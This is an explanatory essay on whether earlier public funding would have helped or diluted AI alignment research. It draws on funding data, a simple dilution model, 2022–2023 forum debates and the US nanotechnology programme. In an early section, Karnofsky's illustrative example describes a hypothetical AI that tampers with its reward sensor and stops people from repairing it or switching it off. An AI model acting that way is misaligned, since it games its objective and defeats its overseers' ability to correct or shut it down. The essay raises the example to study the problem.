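# Would earlier government funding have helped or diluted AI alignment research?

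## The question, its terms and who paid for alignment before 2023

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their designers intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Until the end of 2022, private donors and AI companies paid for most of it, and governments paid for very little. Alignment researchers have disagreed, most openly in 2022 and 2023, about whether the lack of government money was a loss. Public funding might have brought university posts, trained people and academic standards years sooner, but it might also have shifted research toward neighbouring topics that grant reviewers already understood. The evidence for either view is indirect, and the answer depends heavily on what form the earlier funding would have taken and which kinds of research count as alignment.

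### Alignment, robustness and fairness

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), described a typical alignment problem for non-specialists in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A reinforcement learning system learns to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind built one that played Atari games, using the game score as its reward and learning which controller inputs raised it. A far more capable system with access to the real world could instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that it always reads the maximum, then stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would satisfy the training objective as written. Tests might never reveal the problem, because a weaker system would not find this solution. The research task is to design training that makes the system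 pursue the outcome its designers intended rather than the reward signal that stands in for it.

Robustness research is work on keeping a system's performance acceptable when inputs are unusual, hostile or different from the training data. Suppose a car's vision system recognises stop signs in clear weather but misses them in snow or when someone has put stickers on them. Everyone agrees on what the system should do. A researcher measures how far accuracy falls on the altered images, changes the training and measures again.

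Fairness research aims to measure and reduce unjust differences in how a system treats groups of people. For example, a researcher might compute the share of qualified job applicants from each group that a screening model rejects. If the shares differ, the researcher adjusts the model or its training data to bring them closer. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter on the donors and organisations behind AI safety, Campos and Schiff place this work in a separate movement, AI ethics, which has its own conferences, jobs and non-profits.

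The boundaries between these categories are loose. A system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in the setting where it trained, and then fail elsewhere. A robustness researcher would call this a failure under shifted inputs, an alignment researcher would call it a wrong goal, and both would be right. The screening model may have learned to copy past hiring decisions, including their prejudice, which is also a gap between what the designers wanted and what they specified. Funders mixed the categories too. Karnofsky's list of useful technical problems ran from teaching systems human values to detecting large changes in their inputs. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had recommended a similar mixture on the advice of two machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt.

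Alignment differs from neighbouring fields in that it must deal with systems more capable than their overseers. The repair to the vision system relies on a person who can recognise a stop sign, and the fairness audit relies on someone who can recognise a qualified applicant. Alignment research has to cover situations where no such person is available. Funded work is on target if it addresses alignment in this sense, whatever the funder calls it.

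### Private money and a small field

| Year | Estimated spending on AI safety | Estimated technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | – |
| 2015 | $3.3m | – |
| 2016 | $6.6m | – |
| 2017 | $10.5m (forecast) | about 30 |
| 2019 | about $40m | – |
| 2020 | $10m–50m | about 50 |
| 2021 | – | fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | – | about 300 (range 99–558) |

The spending figures for 2014 to 2017 come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Those for 2019 and 2020 are estimates by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* brings together. All these figures include strategy and outreach as well as technical research, so spending on alignment itself was lower. The 2014 to 2017 figures also leave out mainstream computer science research on verification, auditing and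 transparency, some of which governments funded. The claim that governments paid for very little is true of work aimed at advanced AI, but not of every topic that might turn out to help.

In 2014 two organisations did nearly all the work on alignment: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The next year the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy recorded about 300 applications for that money, asking for nearly $100 million in total. By the end of 2016 the largest technical group, at MIRI, still had only seven research fellows, and the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that DeepMind's group had the equivalent of three or four full-time staff.

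Open Philanthropy then became the main funder. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 of them, found that the yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021. This trend fits the data poorly, accounting for 42% of the variation, partly because the foundation paid out large multi-year grants in single years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became the chief donor to a second fund in 2019. A third, the FTX Future Fund, committed roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, and closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Companies paid for their own teams. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that four firms spent about $32 million a year on theirs around 2023, based on guessed team sizes multiplied by guessed salaries. Private giving continued at this scale afterwards, and the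 same overview estimates that Open Philanthropy alone gave $63.6 million in 2024.

Estimates of the number of researchers are less certain than the funding figures. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gathers earlier guesses and adds its own tally of 300 for 2022. That number is higher partly because it counts more broadly, including about 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a specialist website, but didn't belong to any listed organisation. An update by the same author, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gave about 50 for 2015. A reader who had been around at the time recalled 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high, because his model used each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding. A few dozen people is a fair estimate for the field between 2015 and 2018.

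Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that some public funders were interested but appeared "to operate under heavy constraints", though he didn't say what the constraints were. How much public money reached the field indirectly, through ordinary university research, depends almost entirely on which research counts as relevant. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates the academic contribution at about $1 million a year, with a lower bound of $220,000 and an upper bound of $64 million.

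### Which government, when, how much and who chooses

The reference case is a programme in the United States or Britain that starts between 2015 and 2018 and spends $10–50 million a year on AI safety. The answer depends on its country, start date, budget and subject.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, spends about $1 billion a year on the subject. The reference programme would take 1–5% of that. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council has about $1.3 billion for mathematics, physics, chemistry and computing together, so the same programme would take up to 4% of its whole budget. An American agency could have set up such a programme as a modest experiment. In Britain, a programme at the upper end of that range would have been a national priority, and many more departments would have had a reason to describe their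 work as safety research. Britain did have the advantage of nearby expertise, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and DeepMind in London.

The programme's size relative to the field depends on when it starts. In 2015, $10–50 million would have been three to fifteen times all spending on AI safety. In 2019, it would have been 0.25 to 1.25 times the estimated total. An earlier programme would therefore have had more power to help or harm the field, but less to build on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research agenda that gave machine learning researchers a shared list of safety problems, appeared only in June 2016. A programme officer inviting proposals in 2015 would have had to define the subject almost from scratch.

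NSF's graduate fellowships cost about $98 million for some 2,000 students, or $49,000 each, so $10 million a year would support about 200 students. The same amount would support 33 industry researchers at the $300,000 each that the Centre for Effective Altruism assumed. The field had about 30 technical researchers in 2017, so most of the supervision for 200 students would have had to come from people who did not work on alignment.

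Funding programmes also differ in who picks the projects. Under panel review, a group of established researchers scores proposals against set criteria. Under the programme director model, used by the American defence research agency DARPA, one appointed expert chooses with wide discretion. Britain's equivalent, ARIA, began work only in 2023, so a British programme before then would almost certainly have used panels. Karnofsky's account of his conversations with 25 AI researchers gives some idea of what a panel in 2016 would have been like. Most had not spent significant time on the risks of advanced AI. Fewer were strong sceptics than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of scepticism declined to talk. This suggests that panels would have been well disposed towards the subject but known little about it, and might well have funded only its most familiar parts.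 A programme director could have avoided that, but could also have spent the whole budget on one mistaken idea.

Private donors would have reacted too. Open Philanthropy chose AI risk partly because few others were funding it, and neglect was one of its three criteria for picking causes. A public programme of $50 million a year in 2015 would have weakened that reason, and the foundation might have given less. Total funding for the field would then have risen by less than the programme's budget.

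### How the money could help or harm

The clearest benefit of government funding is university posts, which last longer than grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned in early 2017 of a possible "funding cliff" the next year, when the academic grants behind much of the new work would run out. The collapse of the FTX fund in 2022 showed how much the field still depended on the fortunes of a few donors. University posts also bring in students, a source of talent that does not depend on people finding the subject through websites and acquaintances.

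Government funding might have made alignment research more rigorous. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of the staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research, so some of their concepts might not apply to real systems. Reviewers from machine learning could have raised this problem earlier. Public money also confers legitimacy. Karnofsky thought that academic AI gave researchers little incentive to work on these risks, and a government grant counts toward hiring and promotion in a way that a gift from an unfamiliar foundation may not.

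Funding can also dilute alignment research through displacement, when existing alignment researchers leave on-target work for topics that are easier to fund. In relabelling, a group that already planned to test image classifiers on blurred photographs describes the same tests in the language of the funding call and wins the money. The programme then reports a safety project, although the research would have happened anyway. If enough such papers appear under the name of AI safety, readers, employers and donors spend longer finding the good ones. The slowest harm comes through training, because a student who spends a doctorate on blurred photographs becomes an expert in them and later supervises students of her own.

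Dilution is a fall in the share of a field's work that is on target. That share can fall while the amount of on-target work rises, so dilution is not a harm in itself, though people often treat it as one.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical field, 50 researchers all work on alignment. A public programme adds 200 people, of whom 10% work on alignment and the rest do robustness or fairness research under the heading of safety. Alignment researchers' share of the field falls from 100% to 28% (70 of 250), which is severe dilution, but the field does 40% more alignment research because their number rises from 50 to 70.

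The gain is fragile. If the new grants draw 20 of the original 50 people into easier topics, the on-target total returns to 50. The gain also disappears if nobody leaves but the extra noise cuts everyone's productivity by about 29%, because 70 people would then do the work of 50. If 10 people leave, a 17% loss of productivity is enough to cancel the gain.

In general, let A be the number of original researchers, N the number of newcomers, p the share of newcomers who are on target, d the share of original researchers whom the programme displaces, and c the proportional loss of productivity. The programme increases alignment research if

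(A(1 − d) + pN)(1 − c) > A.

When c is zero, this reduces to pN > dA, so the on-target newcomers must outnumber the people who leave. When d is zero, it becomes c < pN/(A + pN), which is 20/70 in the example. The condition does not depend on the on-target share of the enlarged field. Someone who objects to dilution therefore has to show that it raises d or c, and someone who argues that a larger field helps has to show that p is not close to zero. The result also depends on how much each newcomer costs. If $10 million funds 33 experienced researchers instead of 200 students, 10% on target means three people, and four departures would cancel that gain.

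The formula's most consequential simplification may be that it treats off-target work as worthless. If a year of robustness research is worth one fifth of a year of alignment research, the 180 off-target newcomers contribute as much as 36 alignment researchers, more than the 20 who are on target. If it is worth a hundredth, their work equals that of fewer than two. Different judgements about relevance also produced the gap between $220,000 and $64 million in the estimates of academia's contribution, and counting researchers cannot show which judgement is right.

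Researchers also differ in quality. Output in most fields follows something like Lotka's law, under which the number of people who produce X papers is inversely proportional to a power of X. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* fitted the law to posts on the Alignment Forum, a crude measure of progress, and got an exponent of 2.3, so for every 80 people with one post there are about 16 with two and 6 with three. Losing the handful at the top would do far more harm than d suggests, and recruiting one or two people like them could justify a programme in which p was tiny. In the fitted model, doubling the number of researchers doubles total output only if the newcomers resemble the existing researchers.

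A new programme can reduce alignment research at first, because it can displace existing researchers as soon as the call opens, while a British doctorate takes about four years. If 10 of the invented field's 50 alignment researchers leave at once, the 20 on-target newcomers produce nothing until they finish their training, and noise does no harm, the field has 40 alignment researchers for four years and 60 after that. It then needs another four years to make up the lost work. On these assumptions, a programme that began in 2015 would have broken even in 2023, and one that began in 2018 would do so in 2026.

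## The 2022–2023 dispute over government money for alignment

Alignment researchers argued publicly about these effects twice, in January 2022 over a campaign to win money from the NSF, and in July 2023 under a post about a shortage of private grants. Both arguments were in comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many alignment researchers discuss their work. The comments are short and some commenters were in a hurry, so readers have to fill in part of the reasoning.

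### The Convergence Accelerator campaign

NSF's Convergence Accelerator programme picks a few practical problems each year and pays teams from universities, companies and charities to work on them. On 13 December 2021, NSF asked for suggestions for its 2023 topics. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the programme had already funded, saw a chance to make AI safety one of them and wrote to the 80,000 Hours mailing list about it. Evan Murphy (2022) shared her appeal more widely in *Action* and asked readers to help with coordinated responses before the 28 February deadline.

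Dori-Hacohen saw a precedent in an earlier request, to which a group of researchers had coordinated their responses. She believed this had led the NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, which brought in $9 million. She also thought that a failed campaign could still help, because the programme managers who read the responses might conclude that AI safety mattered. However, the lobbying may not have been decisive in 2021. NSF described the disinformation topic as a complement to work across the federal government, and a presentation by NSF (2022) listed "community readiness and Administration priorities" as the grounds for choosing topics. A letter-writing campaign could show that researchers were ready, but it could not make AI safety an administration priority.

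The programme also suited alignment poorly. NSF's form asked each respondent to name a pressing social need, the organisations already contacted about it, and results that a team could deliver within three years. In 2022 nobody was using AI systems more capable than their overseers, so an alignment proposal had no users to consult. A robustness proposal to test medical software on unfamiliar scans would have met every requirement. If the campaign had succeeded, the form would have favoured robustness research before reviewers read any proposals.

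The AI safety proposal did not succeed. NSF paid for workshops on eleven ideas and used the results to choose its topics for 2023, which were fair access to water, chemical sensors and designs inspired by biology. Its announcement names some of the workshops behind those three topics but none behind the ideas it rejected, so it does not show how far AI safety got. The funding at stake was modest. NSF gave 15 teams on the water topic $9.8 million for their first phase, about $650,000 each. A separate NSF programme on the safety of machine learning systems opened in 2023.

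### Legitimacy and the fear of lock-in

Supporters cared more about the standing that grants would bring than about the grants themselves. One LessWrong commenter expected the field's improved status with government and universities to matter more than the extra income, because an NSF grant gives credibility to a whole line of research. People working on AI policy would also benefit from research that outsiders found credible. A supporter of the campaign agreed, and thought the AI safety community exaggerated the bad incentives in universities and undervalued having many more very intelligent people work on the problem.

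Neither of them had evidence on how many academics would join. In 2016, Karnofsky had met fewer strong sceptics among AI researchers than he expected. This could mean that the researchers only needed a respectable way to join, or that they were politely interested but had no intention of changing subject.

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how safety researchers built their own channels for sharing results outside conventional publishing. One reason was speed. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, explained that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Government grants would have pushed researchers to publish conventionally, since universities and review panels count papers. Spending time on papers in exchange for expert criticism would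 have mattered little to a researcher in 2016 who expected human-level AI to take decades, but it matters more to someone who expects it in two years.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Murphy's post worried about the campaign succeeding too soon. If the field entered the mainstream with its existing way of understanding the problem, thousands of people would learn that approach, build careers on it and be slow to accept another. Staying small for one more year might let the field find a better approach that, once introduced to universities, would solve the problem two years faster than the old one. In that case, entering early would delay the solution by a year.

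When asked whether this was likely, the commenter would not put the chance of something similar below 6%. A 6% chance of a one-year delay means an expected loss of about three weeks, so mainstream adoption would only have to speed up the research by slightly more than that, on average, to be worth it. The argument becomes serious if the delay could last a decade, or if the field is clearly close to a better approach. The commenter wanted people to take precautions when introducing the field to academics, and did not argue for keeping it out of academia. The argument is stronger for 2015, before the field had a shared agenda.

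Another commenter separated two complaints about universities that are often conflated. The first is that the incentives are so bad that anyone who tries to do valuable work loses out and eventually leaves, which the commenter thought was overstated. The second is that universities distribute money by a process only loosely connected to good research, so some people do valuable work and many do not. This seemed right to the commenter, who was more worried about harmful research than useless research and mentioned federal money for gain-of-function experiments, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The commenter thought NSF money would most likely dilute the field but still reduce AI risk, with much of it going to pointless projects and a smaller amount to very valuable ones. The commenter still leaned slightly against the campaign, because the possible harms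 looked much larger than the possible benefits.

### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Murphy that NSF involvement was likely to be "net-negative for the world". Pressed for his reasons, he gave five in what he called a very rough outline.

The first was that the field already had plenty of money, and on the figures for that year, he was right. A later tally put Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI safety grants at over $70 million. A sum the size of the water grants would have added roughly a tenth to the total of those grants and the FTX fund's commitments. A commenter called Larks also thought the field had enough money. The Accelerator's budget was about $12.5 million, out of the NSF's $8.5 billion. Larks argued that even if the NSF somehow spent 2% of its whole budget, or $170 million, on AI safety, private funders would happily have paid for that amount of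 good proposals themselves, but they lacked the proposals.

Murphy answered that the surplus might not last until 2023, because a wave of new researchers could use it up. Habryka saw no substantial chance of a change within the next few years. Larks thought donors would probably withdraw only if they had encountered convincing new arguments against the work, in which case the shortage would be reasonable. The FTX fund collapsed ten months later for reasons unrelated to the merits of alignment research.

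This objection hardly applies to 2015 through 2018, when the field had far less money. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute received far more funding requests than it could meet. Someone could have agreed with Habryka in January 2022 and still thought that public money would have been valuable in 2015.

Habryka's second reason came from talking, over the years, to several recipients of government grants at alignment and effective altruism organisations. He believed that every one of them regretted taking the money and found that it strongly distorted their research. This is the only first-hand evidence anyone offered in either thread on whether grants divert existing researchers from their intended work, and it is anecdotal. He did not say how many people he had spoken to, which agencies had paid them or what they had changed. Satisfied grantees had less reason to bring the subject up with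 him. His report does at least concern the existing researchers whose loss would have harmed the field most.

Habryka also thought that agencies like the NSF had derailed whole fields by changing what researchers were rewarded for, and gave nanotechnology as his example. This historical claim can be checked against the record of the American nanotechnology programme. His fourth reason was that NSF involvement would attract hostile people who would distract and disrupt the field. He named no one and described no mechanism, so there is little to assess.

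The last reason was that the prestige and legitimacy of alignment research could themselves do harm. Respectable research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, shows governments and companies that such systems are possible and powerful, and some may then race to build one. Habryka found it plausible that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks, had done harm in this way, though he said he was still confused about the question. If he was right, early public money was more dangerous than late public money. An official programme on controlling superhuman machines could have alerted governments and companies to the importance of AI in 2016, but most already knew of it by mid-2023, after the success of ChatGPT.

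### A proposal to narrow the scope

Murphy read the replies and concluded that most of the worry was about vague grants for work that was safety research in name only. He suggested asking the NSF to fund one well-defined subject, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs by examining its internal parts. Most alignment researchers agreed that the field was useful, it needed many more people, and its concrete, experimental work was less likely to drift from its purpose.

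A narrow scope makes relabelling difficult, because a group that tests image classifiers would find it hard to describe its work as reverse-engineering a network. But it also commits the whole programme to one approach, which the commenter who feared lock-in wanted to avoid, and it requires someone to choose the right approach in advance. There was an obvious candidate with published results in 2022 but not in 2015, when a narrow call for proposals might have tied several cohorts of students to an idea that the field soon abandoned.

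The proposal was a poor fit for the Accelerator in any case, because the programme required deep collaboration between disciplines and sectors. Larks would probably also have objected, since he was less concerned with the name of the topic than with the reviewers, who could have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem. A tighter scope limits the mistakes such reviewers can make, but it doesn't help them pick the best proposals within it.

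### The shortage of mid-2023

In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that grantmakers had started to run short of money within the previous month or two. For years they had told him that they had more money than good projects. His report was based on casual conversations, but a commenter soon added figures from a rejection email. Lightspeed Grants, a new private fund with $5 million to give away, had received about 600 applications for a total of roughly $150 million, so it could fund about 3% of the amount requested.

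Readers disagreed about the cause. One thought the FTX money had drawn many people into the field and then disappeared, leaving them to compete for what remained. Another had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that the organization had too few people qualified to assess grants. A member of FAR, a research non-profit, pointed out that most of the field's money came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy, and thought new funders would be good for the field even apart from the extra money, because they would add capacity to judge proposals.

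Someone then asked why nobody was lobbying for public funding. Wentworth replied that he would choose no funding over public funding, because the incentives attached to public money would "spell doom for the field". He thought the existing privately funded community was better than either alternative, but believed a community of hobbyists would do better than a government-funded one. A critic found this implausible, since almost everyone who had contributed to alignment had been supported by other people's money.

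### The dilution argument, premise by premise

Wentworth explained his view by comparing another commenter's hypothetical of $100 billion a year for alignment with the American "war on cancer".

1. The officials who control public money cannot judge alignment research, so they distribute it for political reasons or defer to whoever the field regards as its experts.
2. The money attracts a flood of people whose projects are about alignment only in name, and they soon make up more than 90% of the field.
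3. Alignment has no reliable test of progress that would expose their work as useless.
4. The median researcher decides which ideas succeed in a field, so its standards shift to protect useless work.
5. Good work becomes hard to find, newcomers train in bad work, and outsiders who consult an expert usually get poor advice.

The sum in Wentworth's hypothetical is 2,000 to 10,000 times the budget of the reference programme. One reply was that his complaints applied to very large sums spent on a hard problem, whoever provided them. A billionaire who gave away $100 billion in a year would also attract opportunists. Wentworth answered that it mattered whether the funder understood the field well enough to pick useful projects, so his argument depends mostly on his claim about officials.

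That claim is empirical, but both sides argued it from impressions. The critics observed that universities support many kinds of specialised research that no politician understands. Politicians set budgets, and scientists on panels or in agencies choose the projects. The government had also shown some sign of understanding alignment. Murphy pointed out in 2022 that the 2019 revision of the federal strategic plan for AI research discussed misspecified goals and the long-term alignment of AI systems with human values. Discussing alignment in a plan does not guarantee that grants will go to the right research, so the funding calls that governments later published are a better test.

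Wentworth argued that private funders should do better because alignment was obscure until recently, so anyone who gave money to it had to understand enough to notice that it deserved attention. This explains well why early donors cared, but noticing a neglected problem is a different skill from choosing between technical approaches to it. A critic who had talked to private grantmakers reported that they mostly went by superficial markers and rarely looked into technical details, and he thought that spreading the money more evenly would probably not be much worse. His report is also hearsay, but it fits what others in the thread believed about grantmakers' capacity. The Long-Term Future Fund made 135 AI safety grants in 2022, apparently with part-time assessors. Wentworth's argument also weakens as alignment becomes popular and donors can fund it because it is fashionable, so it was much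 stronger in 2015 than in 2023.

The predicted flood could plausibly have come from researchers relabelling their existing work. Larks wrote in 2022 that the best safety researchers would prefer private grants, which were quick and simple, leaving the NSF's slower ones to established academics who could rephrase what they already did. This depended on private money being easy to get. When Lightspeed could meet only 3% of requests, many good researchers would presumably have been willing to wait six months for an NSF decision, which would have improved the mix of applicants.

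Wentworth's main critic used a simpler model, in which the quality of a field depends on the nature of its subject, who entered it first and how many secure research posts it has. He saw little evidence that public money makes any of these worse. France has unusually many permanent research posts for its size, all of them public, and by his count French mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States, which has about five times the population. The comparison supports secure posts more than public funding, because American mathematics also relies heavily on public money. France differs mainly in offering long careers instead of short grants, and a government programme for alignment could have offered either.

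Another commenter objected that mathematics was almost the opposite of alignment. A mathematician can check a proof line by line. An alignment paper may contain valid mathematics and still have no bearing on real AI systems, and its relevance is much harder to check than its proofs. Wentworth granted that cancer research had advanced despite its waste, because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but he thought alignment had no equivalent. If a method appears to make today's systems follow instructions, researchers still learn little about whether it would work on a system capable of deceiving them.

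Critics replied that some alignment research does get good feedback. Interpretability researchers can test their claims about a network by altering the relevant parts and observing the effects, and people who train small systems by reinforcement can see whether those systems pursue the wrong goal. Wentworth accepted this and said that such work could be a useful foundation. But he argued that people are likely to fix the dangers they can see coming anyway, so a field that follows good feedback will neglect the worst ones. His answer makes Murphy's proposal for a narrow call less attractive, since interpretability appealed to Murphy because it is concrete and empirical.

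It also exposes Wentworth to the best question in the thread, from his main critic, who asked whether anyone could tell good alignment research from bad, and if so, why private funders would be better at it than public ones. If nobody can tell, private grants are guesses too. If a few experts can, a government could appoint them, which is the purpose of the programme director model. Wentworth's argument works only if some people have good judgement but the process governments use to find experts passes over them. This may well be true of panels that draw on the most senior people in a neighbouring field, but it is less convincing for a programme run by one well-chosen person.

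Wentworth used psychology to support his claim that the median researcher sets the standards. The best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise a weak study, but the typical one did not, so weak studies became famous before other researchers failed to replicate them. The example is real, but a single field cannot establish a general law, and academic psychologists also ran many of the replications that exposed the problem. One commenter cited machine learning as a counterexample, because it was huge, "largely publicly funded" and still made rapid progress, perhaps helped by leading conferences that rejected about three quarters of papers. Companies paid for much of the leading work by 2023, so the claim about public funding is doubtful. Machine learning also has benchmarks, so the comparison depends partly on the earlier question of whether alignment has any.

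Wentworth illustrated the last step with a folk tale. A farmer forces a leprechaun to show him which tree its gold is buried under, ties a ribbon around the tree and makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it. When the farmer returns with a shovel, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. Wentworth's point was that good research would still exist in a flooded field but would be hard to find, so he was untroubled when his critic challenged him to name one kind of research that public funding would have prevented. When the critic asked whether he had any evidence beyond an "anecdotal leprechaun", Wentworth did not produce a measurement.

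If only 5% of newcomers to the invented field of 50 alignment researchers work on alignment, off-target work reaches 90% of the field once 900 people have joined. At $49,000 a student, that costs about $44 million a year, so the reference programme could have paid for an influx as large as Wentworth feared. The field would then have 95 alignment researchers instead of 50. Unless some of the original 50 left, confusion would have to cut everyone's productivity by 47% before the newcomers did net harm. Wentworth said that a little bad work hardly matters, and that trouble starts when competent researchers can no longer find each other. He didn't say how much bad work that would take. For it to happen in 2015, a few dozen people, most of whom could have known one another personally, would have had to lose touch.

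His conclusion was less firm than his opening remark. He was confident that a large injection of undirected public money would do at least ten times less good than its size suggested, but the dilution argument alone left him unsure whether it would be worse than no funding. He expected net harm because he thought the money would also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. With that effect included, he thought the result was "pretty robustly negative".

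The capabilities claim is empirical, and he cited no evidence for it in the exchange. It is most plausible for programmes that pay for general improvements in reliability, since more reliable products are also more useful. The size of the effect would have depended on what else was driving progress, and $10–50 million a year was small compared with what companies spent on AI even in 2018.

### Later positions

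A later LessWrong post, *AI Safety Orgs Should Apply for Government Grants*, accepts much of the case against public money but urges alignment researchers to apply before most of the funds open. Its author expects governments to spend much more on AI safety without knowing what to fund. The author predicts that well-connected charities will acquire superficial expertise and win most of the money for projects such as testing systems for bias or teaching the public about misuse. Officials will then judge later proposals by the ones they have already approved, and serious alignment research will look strange to them.

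On this account, a field's first grant applicants have a lasting influence on what counts as safety, so a programme in 2015 or 2016 would have been unusually important, for better or worse. The few alignment researchers of the time could have shaped what counted as safety if most of them had applied, but they would have had to give up a good deal of research to do so. The post cites a study in which Australian researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal, whereas private funders sometimes accept two pages. At that rate, one application each would have taken about 15% of the field's working year, with no guarantee of funding. Established university groups had experience writing proposals and staff to help, so they would probably have made up most of the first round.

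Some researchers now accuse private funders of distorting the field too. A LessWrong commenter complained that one large grantmaker's preference for empirical work had unbalanced it. The commenter also described people who took jobs on projects they could tell would not matter, because those were the jobs available, and had recently met two who had burned out as a result. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, participants worried that newly rich employees would fund mostly technical work and that one company's view of how to make AI safe would become the whole field's. These complaints are no better documented than Habryka's account of regretful government grantees, but they suggest that the regrets he described should be compared with those of people who took private money. Neither side attempted that comparison in 2022 or 2023.

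## Nanotechnology after the US national programme of 2000

Nanotechnology was Habryka's example of a field that government money had derailed. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler made the word famous by describing machines that would build products molecule by molecule. In 2000 the United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), under which federal agencies have spent billions of dollars on research into very small structures, mainly new materials, chemistry, electronics and medical devices. Little of that money went to Drexler's machines, and nobody has built one. Critics of public funding fear that earlier government money would have done the same to alignment research.

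### Drexler's idea and the official definition

Drexler outlined his plan in 1981. Chemists would learn to design protein molecules that worked as simple machines, and those machines would build a second generation able to make devices to exact atomic specifications. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, he called the later machines assemblers. An assembler would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece, let it bond there and fetch the next one, whereas in most chemistry molecules drift through a liquid and react when they happen to collide. Assemblers would also copy themselves, so a few could grow into a factory. Drexler called this molecular manufacturing. In a letter to the American president, he predicted that it would produce computers a billion times more powerful than those of the day, aerospace vehicles with 98% less structural mass and medical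 tools that repair cells.

The word "nanotechnology" already had other meanings. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) traces it to Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher who used it in 1974 for machining to within a micrometre. By the late 1990s, scientists were applying it to many kinds of research on small structures. In *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, Smith (1998) put worldwide spending at over $1 billion a year and observed that most researchers were pursuing small parts of their own disciplines' usual interests.

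Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted to turn the scattered American nanotechnology projects into a national programme. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian McCray (2005) describes him as determined to rid the subject of exaggerated claims. Roco organised a workshop in 1997 with two university researchers, then chaired the group of federal officials who wrote the plan for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI).

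The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) defines nanotechnology to cover materials and systems with features of about 1 to 100 nanometres that have new properties because of their size. A coating that is tougher because its particles are very small would qualify, even though no machine put the particles in place. An assembler would qualify too, since the same passage describes nanotechnology as "the ability to work at the molecular level, atom by atom". The definition therefore allowed for Drexler's idea, but only as one of a great many things a grant could pay for.

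The list of goals did more to exclude molecular assembly. The plan's nine "grand challenges" covered materials, electronics, healthcare, the environment, energy, small spacecraft, biological sensors, transport and national security. None was to build a machine for assembling molecules. Officials mentioned building products up from atoms and molecules as a possible breakthrough, but they set no target for building the tools this would need.

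They had nevertheless borrowed from Drexler to sell the programme. Drexler had testified in 1992 to a Senate subcommittee, where Al Gore responded enthusiastically. In 1998 Neal Lane, who became President Clinton's science adviser that year, told Congress about manufactured objects that would repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler's writings. In McCray's account, Drexler's predictions brought nanotechnology to politicians' attention and prepared the way for a more conventional research programme.

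### Who received the money

Clinton's first request would have raised federal spending by 83% in a single year.

| Agency | 2000 | Request for 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $97m | $217m |
| Department of Defense | $70m | $110m |
| Department of Energy | $58m | $94m |
| National Institutes of Health | $32m | $36m |
| Department of Commerce | $8m | $18m |
| NASA | $5m | $20m |
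| Total | $270m | $495m |

Congress granted somewhat less. McCray puts the figure at $465 million, while Lane and Kalil (2005), who had both promoted the programme inside the White House, put it at $422 million in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The annual budget had passed $1 billion by 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) puts the total from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion.

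The NNI gave out none of this money itself. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an official review of the programme, it coordinated agencies that each ran their own grants. No one was responsible for checking whether the whole portfolio was missing something. Drexler's idea needed an agency to adopt it, and each agency had its own mission and established researchers.

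About 70% of the new money was to go to universities. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007), a history of the field, counts 24 research centres that the NSF, NASA and the Department of Defense set up at universities and government laboratories, and finds that they received a disproportionate share of the funding. Biomedical researchers did well later, when the National Cancer Institute began a five-year, $144 million programme on nanotechnology for cancer. Competition for funding was strong even for conventional work. In one round the NSF could fund only six of 48 proposals for nanoscale centres.

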